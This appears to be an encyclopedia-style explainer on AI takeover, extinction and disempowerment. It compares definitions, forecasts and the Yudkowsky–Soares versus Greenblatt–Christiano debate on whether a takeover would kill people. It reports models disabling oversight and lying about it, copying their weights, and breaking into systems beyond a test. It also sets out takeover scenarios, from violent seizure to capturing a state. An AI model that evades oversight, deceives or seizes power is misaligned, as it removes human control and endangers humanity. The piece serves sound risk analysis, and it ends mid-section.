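# Would an AI takeover count as the end of the world? Extinction, loss of control and forecasts of survival to 2050

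## What takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effectively all power over the world, against the will of the people who held it. Most discussion concerns *misaligned* systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend and would reject. The worry is about as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. More recently, people have used surveys, tournaments and private bets to estimate the probability that AI will end the world by some date. They often leave "the end of the world" vague, and a takeover could fit some meanings of the phrase but not others.

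Suppose that misaligned AI systems hold all power by 2045. Many people die along the way, but three billion are still alive in 2050. They grow food and raise children, and some run their own villages, but they cannot change what the AI systems do with the planet. In 2026 a forecaster had given a 90 per cent chance that the world would survive to 2050. Someone can know every fact about this case and still not know whether to count the world as having survived. The disagreement is partly about words, but people choose different words because they care about different losses.

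### Takeover and loss of control

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, defines a takeover as misaligned AIs "seizing effectively all power", by which he means all the power of civilisations that began on Earth. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned.

Greenblatt's definition excludes AI systems that gained power by paying or trading for it, in deals they largely kept. AI systems that bought most of the world's factories and honoured their contracts would not count as having taken over, even if people owned very little at the end. The definition also excludes a coup in which a human group seizes the world with obedient AI systems, because he counts AIs as misaligned only if no other human group controls them. He leaves out futures in which digital post-humans, such as emulations of human minds,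 hold an appreciable share of the power. So someone who gives takeover in this sense a 10 per cent chance may well give a higher chance to the broader claim that people will no longer be in charge.

In that broader condition, called *disempowerment*, humans are alive but no longer decide what happens to them or to the world. Greenblatt notes that every takeover with survivors produces it. It could also happen without a seizure of power, if governments and firms handed one decision after another to AI systems until nobody could take those decisions back.

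*Loss of control* is the least settled of these terms, and official bodies have defined it at quite different levels of severity. Bengio and colleagues use it only for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had a slightly different test, requiring "no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites that earlier wording alongside the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has a lower bar. The code defines the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The newest definition, from a United Nations body of forty experts, is just as broad. The Independent International Scientific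 Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

If a single agent copied itself to a rented server and evaded its operators for two weeks before they shut it down, the incident would meet the UN panel's definition, because the operators could not reliably stop the agent during that time. It would not meet the 2026 Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was only inconvenient.

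Writers also differ over whether loss of control requires AI systems to take control. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter to *active* loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight, and deal elsewhere with the *passive* kind, where people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts both under one heading.

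The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the Safety Reports, states that an irreversible loss of control of some systems is "not necessarily catastrophic". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is more pessimistic. It describes unrecoverable futures that last indefinitely and range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, but these do not always involve extinction. Loss of control therefore covers everything from one runaway agent to a takeover, so its probability cannot be used as the probability of a takeover, let alone of everyone dying.

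### Extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe

Human extinction means that no human beings are left alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that a catastrophe could cause extinction without killing everyone directly. It would have to eliminate virtually all humans, across the wide range of environments they live in, and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Extinction can therefore become inevitable while some people are still alive, and a forecasting question may use a threshold such as fewer than 5,000 people instead of zero.

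Greenblatt's definition for Redwood Research is stricter about the number of deaths and looser about the date. Every human must die because of the takeover and within 300 years of it. That window is sensible for asking what a takeover does to the species, but of little use for forecasting 2050. If AI systems seize power in 2045 and the last human dies as a result in 2200, the takeover has caused extinction in Greenblatt's sense, but a forecast that humans would be alive in 2050 was still correct.

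He also has to define death, since the AI may be able to edit minds. He counts a person as dead if the AI alters them without consent, so drastically that they have wildly different preferences. Someone who agrees to *uploading*, the copying of a mind into software, is still alive under his definition. He also does not call it extinction if humans make an informed decision to cease to exist, or to turn themselves into something very inhuman, when they could have gone on as they were.

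*Unrecoverable collapse* is a catastrophe short of extinction in which population or output falls to a very low level and never recovers. It need not involve AI. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller humanity at subsistence level, and advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges.

Philosophers usually use the term *existential catastrophe* to cover both extinction and other outcomes that seem about as bad. Two definitions are most widely used. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's, from 2013, defines existential *risk*, the risk of such a catastrophe. As ÓhÉigeartaigh gives it, an existential risk is one that could cause the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently destroy most of its potential for "desirable future development". (The word "premature" is needed because, as Greaves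 observes, humanity will go extinct eventually, if only at the heat death of the universe.) Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The two definitions are largely equivalent for an asteroid strike but may differ for an AI takeover. Suppose AI systems kill everyone and then build a thriving machine civilisation. The machines are intelligent and came from Earth, so if they also count as life, Bostrom's extinction clause is not met, and whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on whether what they go on to do is *desirable*. On Ord's wording, humanity's potential has been destroyed, unless "humanity" is stretched to include successors that humans built. Greaves thinks a definition tied to the human species is too narrow, and allows that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an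 impartial point of view if the AI is intelligent and sentient.

The two definitions differ less in the case with three billion survivors, because people who will never again have a say in their future have lost most of what they might have made of it. The difficulty is knowing that the loss is permanent. Greaves imagines an AI-facilitated totalitarian takeover that seems very likely to last. An observer shortly afterwards would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but if the term means that most of the value of the future has in fact been lost, the observer cannot be certain, since the regime might fall. One solution she explores is to judge an event by how much *expected* value it destroys, so that a takeover that will very probably last counts at once. This may work for philosophical purposes, but the person who settles a forecasting question in 2050 cannot look up the expected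 value of the entire future.

| Outcome | Terms that apply | Terms that do not |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent evades its operators for a fortnight | Loss of control, on the broader definitions | Takeover, disempowerment, extinction, existential catastrophe |
| AI systems seize all power in 2045; three billion people are alive in 2050 | Takeover, loss of control, disempowerment; existential catastrophe if it lasts | Extinction |
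| AI systems seize all power in 2045; everyone is dead by 2050 | Takeover, loss of control, extinction; existential catastrophe unless the machines' future is a good one | Disempowerment, which needs survivors |
| People hand decisions to AI systems bit by bit and cannot take them back | Disempowerment, passive loss of control; existential catastrophe if the future is much worse for it | Takeover, extinction |
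| A human regime uses obedient AI to rule the world for good, and most people live badly | Existential catastrophe | Takeover, loss of control, extinction |
| War leaves scattered farming communities and industry never returns | Unrecoverable collapse, existential catastrophe | Takeover, loss of control, extinction |

### Three rules for counting

Because it is so hard to check whether an existential catastrophe has happened, a forecast about the end of the world needs a cruder test. Most such tests are versions of three rules. Under the *extinction rule*, the world counts as having ended only if no humans, or almost none, are alive. Under the *mass-death rule*, it counts as having ended if a stated large share of humanity has died. Under the *control rule*, it counts as having ended if humans have permanently lost control of their future, regardless of how many survive.

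The 2026 forecast came true under the extinction rule, because three billion people survived, but it failed in 2045 under the control rule, assuming that the loss of control is permanent.

The mass-death rule can't be applied until someone chooses what share of humanity must die. More than eight billion people are alive today. If the population is at least that large when a takeover begins and falls to three billion within a few years, roughly six in ten people or more will have died. That counts as the end of the world if the threshold is half of humanity, but not if it is nine-tenths. Published thresholds for the lesser category of "global catastrophe" vary even more. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of ten million deaths (or ten trillion dollars of damage) and another of 10 per cent of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1 to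 5 per cent of those then alive, which exceeds the first threshold but not the second. A mass-death rule that used the first threshold would count that pandemic as the end of the world.

If the AI systems in the story killed nobody, the world would count as lost under the control rule but not under the extinction or mass-death rules. The control rule is harder to apply to a nuclear war with no AI in it, because it is unclear whether scattered farmers who answer to no one, but can never rebuild an industrial society, control their future. The rule fits takeovers well and other disasters rather badly, which matters when a forecast of survival is meant to cover every danger at once.

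The remedy is *resolution criteria*, the written conditions that decide whether a forecasting question is settled as yes or no. The same sentence about the world surviving means something different under each of the three rules, and each meaning can have a different probability. To take invented figures, two forecasters might both think a takeover by 2050 has a 20 per cent chance, and that one such takeover in four would leave nobody alive by that date. Leaving other dangers aside, the one using the extinction rule will report a 95 per cent chance of survival and the one using the control rule will report 80 per cent. An onlooker would conclude that they disagree about AI, even though they gave the same estimates for takeover and extinction.

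Good criteria for judging these forecasts specify a number of survivors, a date, and whether uploaded people count as people. For loss of control, they also name a person or body with the authority to decide whether control has been lost permanently. Without these details, nobody can score the forecast afterwards, and a forecaster who was wrong can claim to have meant something else. People often state a *p(doom)*, their probability of a disastrous outcome from AI, without defining either the outcome or the date.

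In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported in the Safety Report that experts were divided, with some calling loss of control implausible and others considering outcomes as severe as human extinction credible. For control to be lost, systems would need the ability to undermine it, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. They judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. In laboratory tests models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, and one had copied what it was told were its own weights to a new server. But agents still lost their way on long tasks, and they could not reliably complete steps of self-replication such as passing a cloud provider's identity checks. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel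 on AI cast doubt on that judgement. It found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all been present together that summer, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two assessments are not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but the panel does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

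## The view that a takeover would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that a takeover by misaligned AI would almost certainly kill everyone. They make the case in a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They also argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to Hiscott's *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

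Yudkowsky and Soares call extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival, but they do not claim complete certainty. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of their book's online supplement, compares the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison, when a brilliant doctor might just conceivably save him. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares limited the claim to AI that people build with something like today's methods and today's poor understanding. Someone can therefore accept the argument and still expect the world to reach 2050, if they think nobody will build such a system by then.

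On this view, the three counting rules give nearly the same answer. A takeover counts as the end of the world immediately under the control rule, and soon afterwards under the other two, once enough people have died. The rules could give different answers only if the takeover came so late that some people were still alive at the 2050 deadline.

### From indifference to extinction

The shortest version of the argument is older than the book. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) asks why an AI that was indifferent to people would bother to destroy them.

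The argument starts from an AI whose aims do not include human welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such aims because developers train a system by rewarding what it does, and many different drives can produce the same behaviour. In one of their examples, an AI that learns to paint a barn red may come to care about red barns, or equally about moving its arm smoothly or getting approving looks from its owner. Nobody can tell these drives apart while the AI is painting the barn, but they lead to very different outcomes once it is powerful enough to get exactly what it wants.

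The next step in the argument is that more matter and energy would serve almost any aim. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues that companies are not trying to build an AI that would be content with a little. If OpenAI's system escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would write it off and train another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and training for hard problems rewards persistence. As an example, he cites a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer.

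That episode shows tenacity on an assigned task, which is different from wanting unlimited resources. Yudkowsky also uses the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which defends every pawn tenaciously but would gain nothing from a second chessboard. His argument also requires at least one of the AI's aims to be open-ended, so that the AI can always do a little better by spending a little more energy. If training leaves an AI with a hundred tangled aims, only one needs to be open-ended. He adds that a lazy AI might find that the easiest option is to build a helper that isn't lazy. Both points are plausible, but he offers them as a sketch of a technical argument and says he includes them with some hesitation. The aims of a trained system might still all have limits.

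On this account, an AI's industrial growth would also kill people as a by-product. An AI that grows as fast as it can will begin on Earth, and in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* Yudkowsky and Soares describe it boiling the oceans to cool its computers and turning the planet's matter into probes. It would hurry because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Later it might build a *Dyson sphere*, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of the Sun's light, and Earth would freeze.

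The argument doesn't depend on the Dyson sphere, though readers often find that part hard to accept. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares's post, finds it much more plausible that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate. That would be enough for the argument to hold.

Soares has a separate reason for the AI to kill people, which is that a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another. The second might be a real competitor even if people themselves were not. He thinks it would be easier to take humanity apart than to watch everyone closely enough to stop them. This is convincing for an AI that has only just won, but less so for one that is firmly in charge. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend under a trillionth of its resources and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of humans seriously inconveniencing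 it. Another commenter suggested that the AI could simply destroy the world's technology, since eight billion people without computers would not produce a rival soon. (Most of them would starve, so this saves the species and not the population.)

On this view, people could not rely on trade with AI to survive. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs six hours to make ten hotdogs and four to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs ten hours for either. If each country wants thirty of both, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50 without trade. If Freedonia bakes all the buns and swaps thirty of them for fifteen hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But these gains don't guarantee that Sylvania will go on existing. If Freedonia could take Sylvania's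 land and get more out of it than Sylvania can offer in trade, it would do better to take it. Similarly, horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but their numbers collapsed because that work did not always cover the cost of their hay.

Greenblatt wrote the most detailed reply to this view, in his notes for Redwood Research, but he accepts most of the argument above. He agrees that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive at all to keep humans alive.

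Reviewers of the book have mostly argued about earlier steps in its argument. Lawfare's review lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. None of these concerns what an AI would do with people after it had taken over.

### What it would cost to spare people

The simplest objection to this view is that space is big enough for an AI to spare Earth. Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave a gap in its Dyson sphere and lose very little energy. Yudkowsky replies that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send someone $77 just because he can afford it, but only if he wants to. Yudkowsky is making the narrow point that, however big the solar system is, people would still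 need an AI that cares whether they live. He adds that the sacrifice could look even smaller, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Christiano and Greenblatt agree that an AI would need some motive to spare humanity, even if doing so took few of its resources. But they object that it would take so few that almost any motive would be enough. Christiano put the gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources.

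Greenblatt thinks nearly all of what an AI would lose by keeping people alive comes from delay. The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, move people into them, pausing if necessary so that they did not die in the meantime, and then carry on. He thinks this would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. If the stock of galaxies an AI can still reach shrinks by one part in five billion each year, a round figure used here for illustration, a month's delay loses it one part in sixty billion. Greenblatt's own estimate of the loss is well under a billionth. Giving the survivors a whole star later would add almost nothing to the loss, because there are so many stars.

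The cheapest ways of sparing people are not the ones that most people would choose, and they do not all count as survival.

| What the AI does | Greenblatt's rough cost | Under the extinction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps Earth habitable and expands elsewhere | Probably under a year's delay; about a billionth of resources or less | The world survives |
| Ruins Earth but keeps people alive in shelters | Probably under a month's delay; well under a billionth | The world survives, if enough people are in the shelters |
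| Scans people's brains and keeps them only as software | Perhaps a trillionth | Depends on whether the criteria count uploads as people |

All three break the control rule. These figures are guesses, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort. The figures also apply only once the AI's hold on power is secure. An AI still fighting for power may find it useful to kill people for reasons unrelated to galaxies.

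Yudkowsky and Soares have not offered a rival figure. They say in the supplement that a gap in the Dyson sphere would have to follow Earth around its orbit, and that heat from the collectors would make the planet too hot for life unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. These points suggest that sparing Earth would take effort, but they do not show that the effort would be large for an AI that could build a Dyson sphere.

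### Why an AI might pay

An AI might spare humans out of plain concern for them. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on strangers they mostly do not care about, and on honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He sees many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it, and knows of no convincing model of AI psychology that rules them all out. Greenblatt thinks a slight respect for what existing creatures want could arise even if developers did only the alignment work their business required.

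An AI might also keep some humans alive in order to trade with someone other than the humans on Earth. In the ordinary version of this idea, the AI spreads through space and eventually meets aliens, some of whom care what happened to the species that built it. If they would trade something for living humans, the AI has a reason to keep some. Soares grants that an AI might save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens.

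The stranger version is *acausal trade*, a bargain between agents who can never communicate. Suppose two people in sealed rooms know that they reason in the same way. Each has a button that costs her £1 and gives the other £100. Neither can find out what the other does, but if one decides to press, she can infer that the other has probably done the same, which would leave her £99 better off. Civilisations too far apart for light to pass between them could be in a similar position. An AI that spares the weak creatures in its power might treat its own choice as evidence that similar minds elsewhere are looking after things that it values. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this kind of evidence is a good reason to act.

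*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes a more concrete bargain. If humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe, it could use a small share of its wealth to simulate societies like its own earlier self. As Christiano describes the idea, some of the simulated AIs would wrongly believe that they had defeated humanity, and those that behaved kindly would receive real resources. An AI that has just won a real war cannot be sure that it isn't one of the simulated ones. In an invented example, the AI puts this chance at one in a thousand, and the reward is a millionth of everything it hopes to own, so the expected reward is a billionth of that total. If sparing people means giving up one part in sixty billion, the expected reward is about sixty times what the AI gives up.

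Greenblatt originally thought it about 85 per cent likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about 20 per cent likely that a small motive would fail to save them. That left roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive would exist and be enough. In the discussion below his notes, he gave a 35 per cent chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would provide the incentive, provided that the AIs take acausal trade seriously and nobody outbids those who want humans to survive. In another reply he put the chance of slight kindness nearer to 50 per cent. He had also become somewhat more pessimistic about how many people would die. These estimates show which way he leans but shouldn't be given much weight, because he says he ran out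 of time to discuss the motives in detail.

### Why it might not

Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply is that an AI that cared slightly about humans would probably not care about the right thing. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* they suppose that an AI acquires a billion preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". It might then grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might decide that nearly all animals count as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms. Its other preferences would also interfere. Humans who love nature might still remove parasites from it if they could, and an AI that liked humans might likewise alter humans.

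Soares said something similar in 2023, calling it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He expected it to build an improved copy of us, which he counts as killing us. He and Greenblatt therefore disagree partly about what counts as death, although Greenblatt also treats drastic alteration without consent as death. They disagree more about how likely an AI is to leave people as they are.

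Several of the outcomes on Yudkowsky and Soares's list are not extinction. A humanity governed for ever by the values of the 2020s, or steered by an AI towards its own odd tastes, would still be alive in 2050. These examples are better evidence that slight concern would not give people a good future than that everyone would die. To get from badly aimed concern to extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a further claim, which they present as a guess, that an AI would not pick up such preferences in the first place. Soares conceded in 2023 that he was not arguing with high confidence against a small human future in an alien zoo or on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer". He said he had not thought much about it because he cares far more about who gets the rest of the universe. A commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed, so anyone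 who tells them they will be should have good grounds.

The behaviour of current chatbots does not settle the matter. A commenter asked Soares why language models that seem to care about people were not evidence against his view. He answered that a model's skill at predicting how a caring person sounds reveals little about what the model cares about, if anything, and that whatever it does care about could diverge from human welfare once it had the power to optimise. The commenter replied that developers now also train models to favour some kinds of text over others, which goes beyond prediction. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for making claims that cannot be tested. On this point the criticism applies to the optimists as well, because nobody can yet observe what an AI does with people it no longer needs.

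After the book came out, a commenter on Greenblatt's notes disputed that an AI which cared slightly about humans would devote a small share of its resources to them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends her whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1 per cent of it on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy, and an AI that liked having humans around could still prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt agreed that an AI would behave this way if it cared only about the final arrangement of matter. He meant an AI that would give up a little to avoid trampling on creatures that already exist. He noted that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thought that this kind of concern described humans and parliaments better than systems trained by reinforcement learning,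 and they agreed to disagree about which kind was more natural. Greenblatt's case depends heavily on this point, and his evidence for it comes mainly from one species, humans.

Trade may not protect people on Earth, because distant buyers may not want what those people want. Some might pay for a frozen copy of humanity, or for a zoo arranged to their taste. An AI that was unsure who was out there might scan everyone, let the bodies die, and keep the scans for whoever turned up. Greenblatt would find it surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people regard as nearly as bad as death, and he thinks that keeping their bodies alive would take few extra resources. But he accepts that some AIs might kill people before working out whether to make such bargains. Soares dismisses the cooperation argument, saying that it had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely, though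 he had not yet written out why.

An agent can also fail to act on a real but tiny preference. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the supplement that hardly anyone keeps the nearest anthill supplied with sugar, although it would cost next to nothing. Greenblatt says the same of human organisations, which are bad at pursuing very small, cheap goals unrelated to their other work. This is compatible with Christiano's list of odd things that people pay for, because humanity funds many minor causes but any particular one usually gets nothing. Humans would stand out to an AI, however, because its training data would be full of them. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that an AI would understand that it slightly wanted people alive and never act on that.

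He takes impatience and competition more seriously. If an AI discounts the future so steeply that it would lose more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month, a billionth's worth of concern for humans will not make it wait. Such an AI would also have less reason to attempt a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal from humans. Competition could be deadly even among patient AIs. If several are racing for territory, the group loses almost nothing if they all pause for a few days, but one that pauses alone may lose most of its share to the others. Unless they can agree to slow down together, each has a reason to keep going while the oceans heat up.

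Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, ahead of Soares's scenario, in which an indifferent AI harvests the resources people need. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. This makes it harder for him to dismiss the argument that an AI would give up little by sparing people, since an AI with no rivals could most easily accept the delay. Many competing AIs would be under more pressure not to delay, unless they made peace with one another. One commenter warned that such a peace might exclude humans, noting that the colonial powers constantly fought each other and still took other peoples' land.

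## The view that a takeover ends humanity's future even if people survive

If Christiano and Greenblatt are right that an AI could spare people using very little of its resources, billions might live through a takeover. Many researchers would still call it an existential catastrophe, because people would have permanently lost the power to decide what happens to them and their descendants. They think the number of survivors affects how terrible a takeover is, but not whether it is an existential catastrophe.

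Ord makes this argument in *The Precipice*, in pages reproduced in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*. He writes that a takeover "needn't involve the extinction of humanity" but could easily still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently given up control over its future. What followed would depend on how a small number of people had set up the AI system. He thinks the outcome might be decent with luck, but people could just as easily be stuck forever in a deeply flawed or dystopian future. He also mentions a slow slide into AI control, the subject of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

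Other researchers treat disempowerment as a disaster in its own right. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls it a catastrophe. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, concludes that AI will disempower humanity by 2100 and says this has "immense moral and prudential significance". Christiano distinguishes dying from having a bad future, and gives the bad future a higher probability.

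### The test of lost potential

Ord bases humanity's potential on the set of all futures open to it at a given time. He deliberately does not say how to turn that set into a value, but he suggests two possibilities, which *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) quotes. One is the value of the best future humanity could still reach. The other is the expected value if humanity followed the best possible policy from now on, which accounts for how hard each future would be to bring about.

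In the scenario of a 2045 takeover, three billion people survive. Before the takeover, people could still have settled other star systems, agreed to leave them alone, or taken ten thousand years to decide. Afterwards they can choose which crops to plant, but anything larger needs the AI systems' permission. If that permission never comes, the best future they can have is village life on one planet. On either measure, they have then lost nearly all their potential, provided that the futures they lost were worth far more than village life.

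Carlsmith points out a problem with counting a future as open no matter how unlikely it is. After a takeover, the AI systems could still choose wonderful futures if they wanted to, just as Carlsmith could jump out of a window, though he won't. If those futures count as open, the takeover may have destroyed nothing. Taking probability into account avoids this problem but raises another: if any large fall in the expected value of the future is an existential catastrophe, then learning that the universe is much smaller than astronomers had thought could be one too. Carlsmith doesn't try to resolve this.

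### What Carlsmith's estimate counts

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He uses a loose definition based on Ord's, in which an existential catastrophe greatly lowers the value of the paths that civilisation "could realistically" take. The word "realistically" excludes futures that the AI systems could choose but almost certainly won't. He invites readers to use their own definition instead.

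His estimate comes from six steps. In 2021 he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had already happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
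| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until AI systems have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

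None of the six steps requires anyone to die. Extinction is one way for the fifth step to come true, but Carlsmith notes that AI systems could also gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. His 5 per cent is therefore an estimate of the chance of permanent disempowerment, not the chance that AI will kill everyone. He reduced it very slightly in case disempowerment turns out not to be so bad.

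The total is also very uncertain. Carlsmith raised it to more than 10 per cent in 2022, and when he tried low and high values for the steps in his original argument, he got totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He says he had not thought very much about the last step. Someone who gave that step a 50 per cent chance but agreed with him about everything else would arrive at 2.7 per cent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates the claim that humanity will be disempowered from the claim that this would be a catastrophe, so a reader can accept the first without the second.

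Carlsmith applies the last step only to unintentional disempowerment. He thinks that sharing power with AI systems may be the right path, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, and that some may have legitimate claims to political rights. But he wants people to choose that path knowingly rather than have AI systems force it on them. If people have been shut out, it makes no difference to him whether one AI system ends up in charge or thousands compete.

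The disempowerment must also be permanent, and people might regain control. Carlsmith thinks that frightening failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and he considers it more likely than not that failures causing a trillion dollars of damage would not lead to permanent disempowerment. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of restoring it. They do not count handing decisions to AI systems as permanent disempowerment if people can still overrule the systems, replace them, or revise the arrangement through their institutions.

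By these definitions, a takeover that people reversed after twenty years would not be an existential catastrophe. The objection therefore depends on how likely the survivors are to recover. Their prospects look poor if the AI systems hold effectively all power. Carlsmith doubts that even a compromise would be stable, since AI systems with long-term goals that had already seized some power would have reason to take more. The AI systems might come into conflict with one another or decide to hand power back, but it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the chance of either.

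### Five takeovers with survivors

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to forecast existential catastrophe, which it defined as extinction or unrecoverable collapse. In a 2024 exchange with the institute, Greenblatt replied that this definition would exclude most of the catastrophes he expected from AI takeover, and he gave five examples.

In the first scenario, AI systems escape human control and seize power violently. They kill billions of people, or at least hundreds of millions, during the takeover or afterwards to secure their position. A reasonable number survive. The AI systems eventually control nearly all resources and leave people perhaps a billionth or a trillionth, out of slight kindness or for acausal trade. Space is so large that people could still support an enormous population of digital minds on that share. Meanwhile, the world economy grows rapidly.

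In the second, AI systems gain control of an AI company, partner with a powerful country, and gradually come to run that country. They take part in trade and diplomacy and keep gaining influence, but killing large numbers of people is never in their interest. At first, a massacre would offend human allies they still need. By the time they no longer need allies, they are so strong that a massacre would gain them nothing.

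In the third, which is more peaceful still, AI systems with some bargaining power negotiate for legal rights and then outcompete people in the economy. They respect the clearest kinds of property, but not looser claims, such as the idea that space belongs to all mankind. Eventually they hold most of the world's power and resources. It is unclear whether this is a takeover. The definition in Greenblatt's notes for Redwood excludes AI systems that gained power through deals they largely kept, and the answer might depend on how much the claim to space matters.

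In the fourth example, the AI systems keep people around and make them do things they have not agreed to. The systems might want to gloat, or training might have left them with some drive that they can best satisfy by keeping humans.

In the last scenario, the AI systems kill nearly everyone, leaving fewer than a million people alive. To keep their options open, they freeze a moderate number of people and make sure they could recreate a human population if they ever wanted one. Later they decide to give humanity a moderate amount of resources.

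| Takeover | Who lives | Who decides | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent seizure | The people whom the AI systems spare | AI systems, except within the small share they leave to people | Up to billions of lives, and nearly all of the resources in reach |
| Capture of a powerful state | Almost everyone | AI systems; their human allies have some influence at first | Control of their governments, and then of the future |
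| Economic competition | Almost everyone | AI systems, which own most things; people manage what they still own | Any say in how most resources are used |
| Humans kept for the AI's purposes | As many people as the AI systems want | AI systems, even in people's daily lives | Personal freedom as well as the future |
| Near-extinction, then restoration | Fewer than a million people, and later anyone the AI systems revive or create | AI systems, including whether the human population recovers | Almost everyone alive at the time, and control over what the species becomes |

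Under the control rule, all five cases would count as the end of the world if the loss of control is permanent. Under the mass-death rule, the near-extinction would count at any plausible threshold, the violent seizure might count depending on the threshold, and the two peaceful cases would not count. Under the extinction rule, none would count unless the near-extinction left fewer people awake in 2050 than a threshold such as 5,000.

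The human population could recover from the near-extinction without people regaining power. For example, ten billion people could be alive in 2200 but still depend on resources granted by the AI systems.

### Whether well-off people have lost much

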